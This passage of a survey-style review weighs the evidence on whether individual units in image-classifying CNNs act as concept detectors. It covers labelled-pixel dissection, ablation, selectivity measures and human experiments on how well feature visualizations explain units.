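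## Testing whether single units are detectors

A count like Øygard's depends on one person's judgement. In 2014, before the toolbox existed, Zhou and colleagues tried to make such judgements more systematic by using outside viewers, a fixed number of images per unit and a rule for when to accept a name for a unit. Later groups replaced the viewers with labelled pixels, switched units off, or counted how many examples of a concept a unit misses. Some found dozens of detectors in a layer and others found none, largely because they measured different things.

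### Sixty images and a 75% bar

Zhou's group compared an ImageNet network with one of the same design trained on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. Scene labels are useful for this question because they don't name objects. A photograph labeled "bedroom" usually contains a bed, but the bed itself isn't labeled.

The group had some reason to expect object detectors. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one at a time until the network no longer recognized the scene. At each step, they removed the object whose loss lowered the network's score for the scene least. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

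"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" examined what each unit responded to by collecting the 60 images that activated it most and showing only the region responsible. This region was found by covering small patches of each image and measuring how the unit's activation changed. On pool5 (conv5 after pooling) of the scene network, the region averaged 72 pixels across instead of the theoretical 195, so a viewer might see a lamp without the bedroom around it.

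Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units on each layer had a precision above 75%.

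This is better evidence than a few examples chosen by a tool's developers, but a broad theme passes more easily than a narrow one. If 35 of a unit's 60 images show lamps and 20 show candles, "lamp" fails with 58% and "light source" passes with 92%. The 60% also includes units for colours and textures. On pool5 of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. The others often detected the same kind of object as another unit. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a particular type of lamp.

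Objects that helped identify scenes tended to have more units detecting them. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene category. Across objects, this count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units detecting the object, compared with 0.54 for the object's frequency in the photographs. This supports the explanation Yosinski's group gave for face and text channels, that a network learns to detect whatever helps it choose a class.

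### Comparing activation maps with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named units automatically instead of having people name them. They merged several existing image collections into Broden, a dataset in which most labels apply to individual pixels. Its labels cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and included almost 1,200 concepts in their tests.

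For each unit, their program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, highlights every pixel above this threshold, and compares the highlighted pixels with those labelled as, say, "lamp". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the relevant images:

IoU = (pixels both highlighted and labelled) / (pixels highlighted, labelled or both)

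The program labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept. If that score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose the pixels a unit highlights and the pixels showing lamps each make up 0.5% of the images. The IoU reaches 0.04 when only 7.7% of the highlighted pixels are on lamps, so more than nine tenths of what the unit highlights could be something else. But random overlap would give an IoU of about 0.0025, so a score of 0.04 is still strong evidence of a connection between the unit and lamps.

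A unit may also be unable to score high for reasons unrelated to what it detects. Neighbouring cells on conv5 are 16 pixels apart, so an enlarged map can't follow the outline of a lamp closely. The fixed 0.5% also limits scores for large concepts. If sky fills 20% of the pixels, a unit that highlights 0.5% can't score more than 0.025, even if every highlighted pixel is sky.

Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Their method is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding how many detectors one network has. It also depends on the available labels, because a unit that reliably detects something Broden doesn't label will still score badly. Within these limits, the names it assigns are reasonable. For conv5 units with a clear theme, online raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written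 by people.

### Are units special, or would any mixture do?

The toolbox's developers hadn't compared their channels with mixtures of channels, so they couldn't rule out that a mixture would look just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues made this comparison by rotating a layer. With only two units, A and B, one possible rotation replaces them with

A′ = 0.6A + 0.8B

B′ = −0.8A + 0.6B

The rotation loses no information, since 0.6A′ − 0.8B′ gives back A. If the next layer first undid the rotation, the network would classify every image exactly as before.

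The group also applied a random rotation to all 256 units of conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet and scored the resulting 256 mixtures as if they were units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations did less damage. Szegedy's group had suggested in 2013 that meaningful directions were equally common everywhere, in which case the number should have stayed about the same. The follow-up *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also concludes that units are more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of directions.

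Random mixtures of units usually have less clear meanings than single units. This is the best support for inspecting units one at a time, as the toolbox does. It doesn't mean that every unit has a clear meaning, and it leaves open whether carefully chosen mixtures would be better than units.

Scene-trained networks had more detectors than ImageNet-trained ones, and the newer VGG and ResNet had more than AlexNet. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. The group suspects that the rescaling lets a network rotate its layers freely.

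They found detectors for people's heads in two AlexNets trained without class labels, one to solve picture puzzles and the other to colour grey photographs. These units can't have developed to help distinguish classes, and neither can the face neuron that Le's group found in their network trained on video frames.

### An airplane unit and 51 kinds of object

In 2020, Bau and co-authors applied a similar method to VGG-16, a deeper network, trained on 365 scene classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and eight colours, and that several units matched "head".

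The method differed in highlighting the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and in using another neural network to label each pixel. The labelling network made it possible to test more concepts (1,825) on any photograph, but it is inaccurate, with an average IoU for objects of only 23.4% when measured against human outlines. A unit may therefore score badly because the labels are wrong.

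The clearest example, unit 150, highlights airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the 365 classes is "airplane", although photographs in a few, such as "runway" and "hangar", often contain one. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also tests the unit on ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data. With a suitable threshold, the unit separates airliners and warplanes from other photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it.

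Airplanes are rare in ImageNet, appearing in about 2,600 of its 1.3 million photographs. Suppose the unit's activation exceeds the threshold for 85.6% of the airplane photographs and stays below it for 85.6% of the others. About 2,200 airplane photographs and 187,000 others would exceed the threshold, so only 1.2% of the photographs above it would show an airplane.

### Fifty lamps out of sixty

Both sides in the dispute about detectors can be right about the same unit. Suppose a hypothetical lamp unit is tested on 1.3 million photographs, 1,300 of which show lamps. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 50 show lamps. But a threshold low enough to include 80% of the lamp photographs (1,040) also includes 5% of the others (about 65,000).

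| | Top 60 photographs | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps above the threshold | 50 | 1,040 |
| Other photographs above it | 10 | 64,935 |
| Precision | 83% | 1.6% |
| Recall | 4% | 80% |

This unit is a lamp detector by Zhou's 75% rule, but it misses 96% of the lamps at the higher threshold, where it looks like one. Lowering the threshold enough to find most of the lamps means that more than 98% of the unit's responses are to other things. The unit still carries information about lamps, because a photograph that activates it above the lower threshold is about 16 times as likely to show a lamp as one chosen at random.

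Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in real units. They ran ImageNet through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and analysed 233 units on conv5, 2,738 on fc6 and 2,239 on fc7. They used ImageNet's classes instead of asking people for a theme.

The main example is unit 1199 on fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the data contain 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so these 59 are only 5% of them. Another 72 don't activate the unit at all.

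To find the best possible threshold, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The highest informedness for unit 1199 was 0.82, which is good, but more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold used were not monarchs. Gale and colleagues call this a false-alarm rate. The term usually means the share of other photographs that exceed the threshold. That share can't be more than 18% here, because specificity must be at least 0.82. The two figures differ so much because there are almost 600 other photographs for every monarch.

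They also looked for a threshold that admits no errors. The best unit, on fc7, responded more strongly to 8% of the monarchs than to any photograph of something else. No unit came near the standard of a "grandmother cell", which would respond more to every member of its class than to anything else.

Network Dissection's detectors did no better on this test. Gale and colleagues took units labeled "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 and ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, including 300 of buses. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 most activating photographs showed no bus. For the unit with the highest bus score in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, none of the 100 showed a bus. A unit in VGG-16 was more convincing because 45 of its top 100 photographs showed buses, compared with only 0.3% of all the photographs.

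Gale's group concludes that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that there is no fixed standard for calling a unit a detector, and suggest one that seems reasonable. Under this standard, there should be some threshold at which a detector catches more members of its class than it misses and responds to them more often than to other things. The units they tested don't meet it. But a hidden unit can be useful without identifying objects reliably by itself, since the next layer combines its output with those of hundreds or thousands of other units. The lamp unit in the table would be useless for detecting lamps on its own, but it could still be a valuable input to a later unit for bedrooms.

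The top nine images give some evidence of a unit's precision but none of its recall. Users of the toolbox can test recall by moving different faces in front of the camera, but only on the few faces they have available.

### Why object classes are a poor test for faces

Gale's method works for monarchs because ImageNet has a class for them. It has none for faces, so a unit like conv5_151 would score poorly no matter how well it detected faces.

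A perfect face unit would respond to every photograph that contains a face and to no others. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* counted 243,198 photographs that contain faces. Even if all of the roughly 1,300 photographs in some class contained a face, they would be only 0.5% of the photographs that activate the unit. Someone who judged the unit by that class would count over 99% of its responses as errors, almost the same as for the butterfly unit.

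This defense doesn't work for the butterfly unit, whose top images nearly all belong to one class. But Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the unit may respond to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere. If that feature were an orange and black pattern, for example, photographs of other things with the pattern would count as errors even though the unit had detected it correctly.

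A proper test of conv5_151 would require photographs labeled by whether they contain faces. Le's group tested their face neuron this way, but the published evidence for the toolbox's channel consists of pictures.

### What happens when a unit is switched off

A unit can respond reliably to something without affecting the output. Ablation tests for an effect by setting the unit to zero for every image and measuring how much worse the network performs.

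Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to check whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest its average for all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that is equally active for all classes scores 0.

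The tests covered a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

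Morcos and colleagues also found that networks forced to memorize random labels were more sensitive to losing units than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images depended less on individual units than the five that did worst. They warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on images optimized for single units, may be misleading, a warning that would apply to much of the toolbox.

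As they acknowledge, their measure is limited because it tests selectivity for classes rather than features. A unit that responded equally to people in half of all ImageNet classes, and to nothing else, would have a selectivity of only about 0.33. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether face or text units matter.

The other limitation of the earlier experiment is that it measured performance only over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, they switched off a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. An average over all classes hides such losses, because a 23-point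 drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units on conv5, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, although removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Both groups were right about what they measured, since the 2018 experiments confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy but showed that they matter more for the worst-affected class.

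The class that loses the most accuracy out of 365 may do badly by chance, since each class has 200 test images and a loss of 10 points is only 20 images. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units and searched the classes in the same way. The largest losses were smaller for mixtures than for single units. This agrees with the rotation experiment in Network Dissection, and it is stronger evidence in one respect, because it depends on how the network uses the units and not on whether people have a name for them.

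Scene recognition usually relies on several units at once. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that the four conv5_3 units in VGG-16 most important for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network was tested on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, a task where random guessing is right half the time.

| Units of conv5_3 left on | Accuracy for ski resorts |
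|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Without the 20 units, the network could hardly recognize ski resorts, but its accuracy in choosing among all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar, on average, for the other classes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drops in accuracy on different ones.

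About 4% of the layer's 512 units are nearly enough to recognize ski resorts, so recognition depends on neither a single unit nor a pattern over the whole layer, the two extremes of the old debate. The units that best matched a concept also tended to be important to several classes, as one would expect if they detect useful parts such as snow or faces.

### Can a network do without selective units?

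Ablation can mislead regardless of which classes are tested. If three units detect snow, switching off one may do little because the other two remain, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that detecting snow is unimportant. The network also learned its later weights with the unit present, so even if it fails when the unit is switched off, it might have learned another solution if trained without it.

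Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by discouraging selectivity during training. They added the average selectivity of all hidden units to the error that training reduces:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α makes selective units increase the loss, so the network learns to avoid them, while a positive α makes it learn more of them.

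For a network with 18 layers trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. A 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell to two fifths of its usual level, and lost only about 2% when selectivity fell to a twentieth. Training for more selectivity made every network worse. The researchers checked whether the networks had just moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, and found that this didn't explain the results.

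So a network can classify images well with hardly any class-selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and calls class selectivity in single neurons a possible red herring. This conclusion is too strong for the networks people actually use. Zhou's network has a bed unit and gets worse without it, even if a network could have recognized bedrooms with no such unit. The penalty also concerns classes, so it acts most strongly on a unit for a single class and less on a unit for wheels or faces, which many classes share.

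### Do other networks learn the same units?

If detectors are a natural product of training, separately trained networks should have similar ones. Li and colleagues counted a unit as matched if its correlation with a unit in a second network was above 0.5. They found no match for 17% of units on conv1, 37% on conv2 and 63% on conv3, and matches were even less common on conv4 and conv5.

A missing match doesn't have to mean a missing detector. The correlations compare activations position by position, so a unit centred on the eyes and another centred on the chin could match badly although both respond to faces. Suppose each is active at 1% of positions and they coincide at 40% of these. Their correlation is then

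(0.004 − 0.01²) / (0.01 · 0.99) ≈ 0.39

which is below the threshold. Networks may also divide a subject among different numbers of units. Li and colleagues imagine one network that uses six filters for human faces and another that uses five.

Separately trained networks look more alike when they are compared by the concepts their units detect than by the units' exact responses. When Bau and colleagues retrained their AlexNet from other random weights, conv5 ended up with similar numbers of detectors each time. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues used three trained networks to learn how a unit's best-matching concepts relate to the class whose accuracy falls most when the unit is removed. They then predicted this class for units in two other networks and were right 39% of the time, out of 365 possible classes. Units that detect the same concept, such as beds, therefore play partly the same role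 in different networks.

### Units with several unrelated preferences

All these tests give each unit one name, which doesn't suit units that respond to several different things. The toolbox's conv5_2 unit responds to dog faces and flowers, and its users had also found single units that detect both wheels and faces. Li and colleagues ask whether such units recur because the combination is helpful, or whether they are imperfect features that training happened to settle on. If the combination is helpful, the unit might have a meaning that people haven't recognized yet.

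Tests for detectors can misjudge units that respond to more than one kind of object. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to faces and wheels, and 33 of its top 60 images show faces while 27 show wheels. Its precision for faces is 55%, so by Zhou's rule it isn't a detector of anything, even though every image shows something it responds to. If its response to wheels is slightly weaker, all 60 images may show faces, and it passes as a pure face detector with 100% precision.

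Network Dissection could reveal the second preference, because it scores every unit against every concept. But Bau and colleagues kept only the best concept for each unit in their counts, even if others also scored above 0.04. Their examples from a scene-trained GoogLeNet include a unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalizations of a concept, which is plausible for horses and dogs, since both are four-legged animals. A jet's fuselage may well look like a white ellipsoid, too. But a wheel and a face have no obvious resemblance except that both are round.

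Gale and colleagues found a more puzzling case in layer fc7 of AlexNet. By the selectivity formula, unit 0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among its top images is the orangutan, at 14%. The formula may be partly responsible. Most images don't activate such a unit at all, so the average for other classes is close to zero, and any class with a few strong responses gets a high score. A unit that responds only to a single photograph of a chainsaw has a perfect selectivity of 1 for chainsaws. Across fc7, units averaged 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best, so a high score for one class doesn't show that a unit ignores the others.

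These measurements date from 2014 to 2020, but the difficulty seems to persist in the 2026 work on generated images. For one unit, Vis-Lens produced images with no clear common theme, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* targets combinations of units instead of single channels.

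## Experiments on what viewers learn from visualizations

Labelled pixels and ablation can establish what a unit does, but not whether a viewer would work this out from its pictures in the toolbox. Yosinski and colleagues expected live viewing to produce "valuable intuitions". One way to test this is to ask viewers which of two new pictures will activate a unit more strongly, since someone who understands the unit should be able to tell. From 2020 on, several groups ran such experiments with still images.

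### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels inside GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images were either photographs or images optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to choose the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

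Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also tried simpler displays.

| Reference images | Participants in experiment | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, nine weak | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong, nine weak | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 23 | 73% | 64% |

The group had included photographs as a simple baseline and was surprised that they worked better than the visualizations. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. People who saw no reference images did little better than guessing.

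With only two options, accuracy overstates how often people know the answer. If a participant knows it on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this simple model, people knew the answer on 84% of trials with photographs (92% accuracy) and 64% with optimized images (82% accuracy). They would then have guessed more than twice as often with optimized images (36% of trials) as with photographs (16%).

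Viewers' experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference to their accuracy. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that looked easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, which makes hand-picked examples less of a concern, at least for this method.

These results suggest that the toolbox's top images are a better guide than its optimized images to which photographs will strongly activate a unit, although its developers devoted half of their paper to improving the optimized images. The comparison is indirect because the experiment used a different network and a newer way of making optimized images. Weakly activating pictures also tended to help the participants, but the toolbox doesn't show them.

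The task also gives photographs an advantage, since the new photographs come from the same extremes as the reference photographs. For conv5_2, the channel for dog faces and flowers, the strongest new photograph would probably be another dog face, so noticing petals in an optimized image wouldn't help a participant. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether optimized images help people find preferences that the top images don't show.

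### Predicting the effect of covering something

Supporters also claim that optimized images isolate what causes a unit's response, for example a dog's eyes without the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with a task that resembles covering part of a scene in front of the toolbox's camera. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to make the unit's activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

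The experiments had 323 online participants, 50 of them in each of the five main conditions. People chose correctly in 60% of trials without reference images and 67% with optimized images. Top photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%. Every kind of reference image was significantly better than none, but optimized images had no significant advantage over the others.

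The group also calculated that someone who knew nothing about the unit could score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. With the reference images, participants scored only about four points higher. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this small gain, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better.

Toolbox users don't have to make this prediction, because they can cover part of the scene and watch the activation map. The poor results with still images therefore support using the live view, which replaces an unreliable guess with a measurement. But each measurement applies to one scene, and it is unclear whether making many of them improves people's predictions about the next.

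People may do better at this task with newer optimized images. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, describes a version of the experiment with 174 people in which the kind of visualization significantly affected whether they chose correctly. But the experiment used output units, each of which stands for a known class, so the result may not hold for hidden units like those on conv5.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

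*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units become easier to understand as networks or their training sets grow. It extended the two-photograph task to nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. With top images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for two newer designs than for GoogLeNet. Optimized images helped less than top images in every network tested with both.

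For two of the networks, they also made the task harder by choosing less extreme new photographs while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and with optimized images it came close to 50%. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but 13,000 of the 1.3 million photographs the toolbox's developers used would activate it even more. The toolbox's nine top images come from the very end of that range, so they may be a poor guide to the moderately strong responses a user is likely to see in front of the camera.

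Even the 80% may overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) repeated the easy task for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have dropped to chance (50%), but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the other network, probably because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the options. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret, with 83% against 80%, but the other network's score is further above its own baseline. The advantage of photographs over optimized images doesn't depend on this shortcut, since it also appeared when Borowski's participants saw one strongly activating picture and no weak ones.

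Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a second option. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new picture where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis included 377 people and six newer networks, and each feature was a combination of units. People were most confident about features from a network called DINOv2 (3.68 out of 5), but for this network they were worst at clicking in the right place and their descriptions agreed least with one another. People's feeling that they understand a feature is therefore weak evidence that they do, and the toolbox's developers offered little other evidence for their claim about intuitions.

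Improving optimized images might make the features easier to describe. Görgün and colleagues had 58 people judge how well synthetic pictures matched a word or a unit's top images, and describe other pictures without any help. In the description task, the median similarity score for their method, VITAL, was more than 0.2 higher than for the comparison methods. This comparison included only optimized images, so it doesn't show that they are now as useful as photographs.

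Testing a whole network this way is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named features and then predicted their activations on further images, which took them an average of 25 minutes for two features.

### When an optimized image misleads

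Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a unit's optimized image could be entirely misleading. They altered a trained network so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimized image showed a doughnut. They did this by adding a component that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and changes the unit's response accordingly. Even when they altered every output unit, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so someone who tested the network on photographs would hardly notice the change.

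The demonstration matters most when an inspector can't trust whoever supplied the network. It doesn't show that the toolbox's images are wrong, because nobody had altered the toolbox's network to deceive users.

To look for a similar problem in an ordinary network, Geirhos's group compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes photographs of a class and the image optimized for that class. They measured the similarity of the activations at each layer. On their scale, 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes, and 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class. The optimized images scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for an optimized cat image were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

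The group concludes that optimized images don't explain how the network processes photographs. A difference in processing is unsurprising in the earliest layers, since optimized images have unusual colours and textures, but it is harder to dismiss in middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The check covered only output units and one method of optimization, so it doesn't show how well an optimized image represents a channel on conv5.

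There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Optimization looks for the picture that activates a unit most, but the location of a function's maximum reveals little about its values elsewhere. Suppose two units have activations ranging from 0 to 100 and share the same most and least activating pictures. A photograph of a lamp might activate one at 90 and the other at 5, and nobody could tell which was which from those two pictures. Always guessing 50 gives an error of at most 50, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

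This proof concerns the worst case, but trained networks aren't arbitrary functions, and people in Borowski's first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images. Top images have much the same theoretical weakness, because they also come from the extreme end of a unit's range. Geirhos's group recommends using optimized images to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods. The toolbox suits this advice well because it has a camera next to the optimized images.

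### What users of interactive tools learned

Developers of interactive tools have also claimed that their tools build intuition. In TensorFlow Playground, users train a small network in the browser and watch its units change. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), Smilkov, Carter and colleagues recommend it as a quick way to develop a feeling for neural networks, but their evidence is informal. Onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed to classify points arranged in spirals, and Reddit users competed to find settings that worked. In *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, Kahng and Chau note that researchers had done little to evaluate such tools with human subjects. They studied their own tool, GAN Lab, by observing users and analysing usage logs.

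The browser tool CNN Explainer displays every activation map of a small network with ten classes and animates the calculations behind them. *CNN Explainer* (2020) reports a study with 16 students, 14 of them postgraduates. The students explored the tool while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and were interviewed, in about 50 minutes. Nearly all the average ratings were above 6 out of 7. The developers believe that participants gained a better understanding of convolutional networks, but the study had no control group and didn't test anyone's knowledge. The developers call for quantitative studies.

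Their observations are still informative, because some students used the tool much as Yosinski's group used the toolbox. One found that the network gave a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers a 20% probability of being a ladybug, and suggested that a red dot was responsible. Another uploaded a picture of himself, which the network classified as espresso, and followed the activation maps backwards to find out why. The study doesn't establish whether either student found the right explanation.

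Sharma and Rawassizadeh later had 31 graduate students try seven tools for five to seven minutes each (*NeuroViz*, 2026). CNN Explainer scored 65.5 out of 100 for usability, slightly below the usual average of 68. TensorFlow Playground scored 77.8, and the researchers' own tool scored 81.0. The students also rated workload, trust and how much the tools had improved their understanding, but they didn't take a test that could confirm these ratings.

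*Transformer Explainer* (2024) measures learning from a tool about the networks behind language models. The tool's users took a quiz, and the developers compared their results with those of people who had read a blog or watched a video. Tool users scored significantly higher on two of six learning objectives, the overall architecture (p = 0.026) and output probabilities (p = 0.011). With six objectives, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p < 0.0083, so the evidence is modest unless these values already include a correction. The tool also differs from a blog or video in more than its interactivity, so other differences may explain the higher scores.

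*Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?* (2025) compared interactive and static versions of the same teaching materials in a controlled experiment. Students learned significantly more from the interactive version about principal component analysis, a method of summarizing many variables with a few. For gradient descent there was no difference, and interactivity didn't affect motivation in either case. The benefit of interactivity may therefore depend on the subject, and learning either of these subjects is not much like working out what a unit in a network detects.

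No published trial appears to isolate the effect of live interaction in a tool for inspecting units. Comparing the toolbox with a printed page of the images that most activate a unit wouldn't isolate this effect, because toolbox users would also see many more images. A fairer trial would pair participants, with one controlling the toolbox's camera and the other watching a recording of the same session, so that both saw the same activations. Each would then predict how the unit responds to new photographs. If the people who controlled the camera did better, the likely reason would be that they had chosen what to test.

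## How inspecting single units spread

The toolbox's GitHub repository had 3,975 stars and 931 forks on 15 February 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. A star works like a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code, so neither number measures how many people got the program running. A later software listing shows about 4,000 stars for the toolbox and 8,204 for CNN Explainer, which needs no installation.

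### A window that was hard to open

New users first had to compile Caffe, then switch to Yosinski's modified branch and compile that, because the standard version lacked deconv and some of the functions that the toolbox calls from Python. Users who skipped the modified branch got an error message when they turned on a backward trace. They also had to install three more packages, download the network and the stored images, and edit a settings file. John Moeller packaged everything in a Docker container, a ready-made environment that avoids most of these steps. According to the README, the container should work even on Windows, though this was unconfirmed.

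The toolbox comes with its own AlexNet-type network and has scripts for downloading two others, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet. Only its own network comes with stored panels, so it is the only one for which users can immediately guess what a unit detects from an optimized image and test that guess with the camera.

That network was already three years behind the best designs in 2015. Researchers soon moved from Caffe to TensorFlow and PyTorch, so the toolbox couldn't load most new networks unless they were converted first. Its developers last changed the code on 13 January 2020, and it had 95 open issues as of the 2024 count.

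### Copies and ports

Arik Poznanski's version of the toolbox removed several of these obstacles. It builds Caffe along with the program and supports networks with branches, such as Inception and ResNet. It also supports Siamese networks, which process two pictures with the same weights to compare them. According to its README, Poznanski tested it on all the major designs from LeNet to ResNet. He also added guided backpropagation as a third backward method.

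Poznanski also added two displays that summarize a channel's behaviour over a whole set of images. The first is a histogram of the channel's activations, which covers the full range, whereas the top-image panel shows only the extreme end. Two channels with the same nine top images look identical in the panel, but their histograms differ greatly if one is active on 1% of photographs and the other on 60%. The histogram also makes it easy to spot a channel whose activations are all zero. A layer full of such channels suggests that something went wrong in training.

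The second display is a table of correlations between the channels of a layer. If many channels rise and fall together, they carry much the same information, and the network is using little of its capacity. Poor starting weights could also have made the channels alike, and a larger network with better starting weights might do well, so the README's conclusion that adding parameters to such a network won't improve its performance is too strong.

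Another program, *visbox* by jjennings955, imitates the toolbox without using its code. This small viewer for Keras networks is, in jjennings955's words, "heavily inspired by (and functionally inferior to)" the toolbox. It keeps the webcam, the grid of channels and the enlarged view of a selected channel, in about 500 lines of code. It has no backward traces or optimized images, and it can't handle networks with branches. Running VGG16, it shows 20 to 30 frames a second on various graphics cards, but only 0.5 to 2 on an ordinary processor. At the slower speed each update takes at least half a second, well over the 0.1-second limit for continuous feedback that Harley used, so without a graphics card the live camera no longer feels immediate with a larger network.

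On the forum for MXNet, another neural network package, dlmon777 asked for something similar to the Caffe tool in *Deep Visualization Toolbox for MxNet*, adding that MXNet's existing display program didn't do the same job. One reply suggested combining that program with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. Another recommended a real-time tool that was "similar" in concept but would have required switching to Keras.

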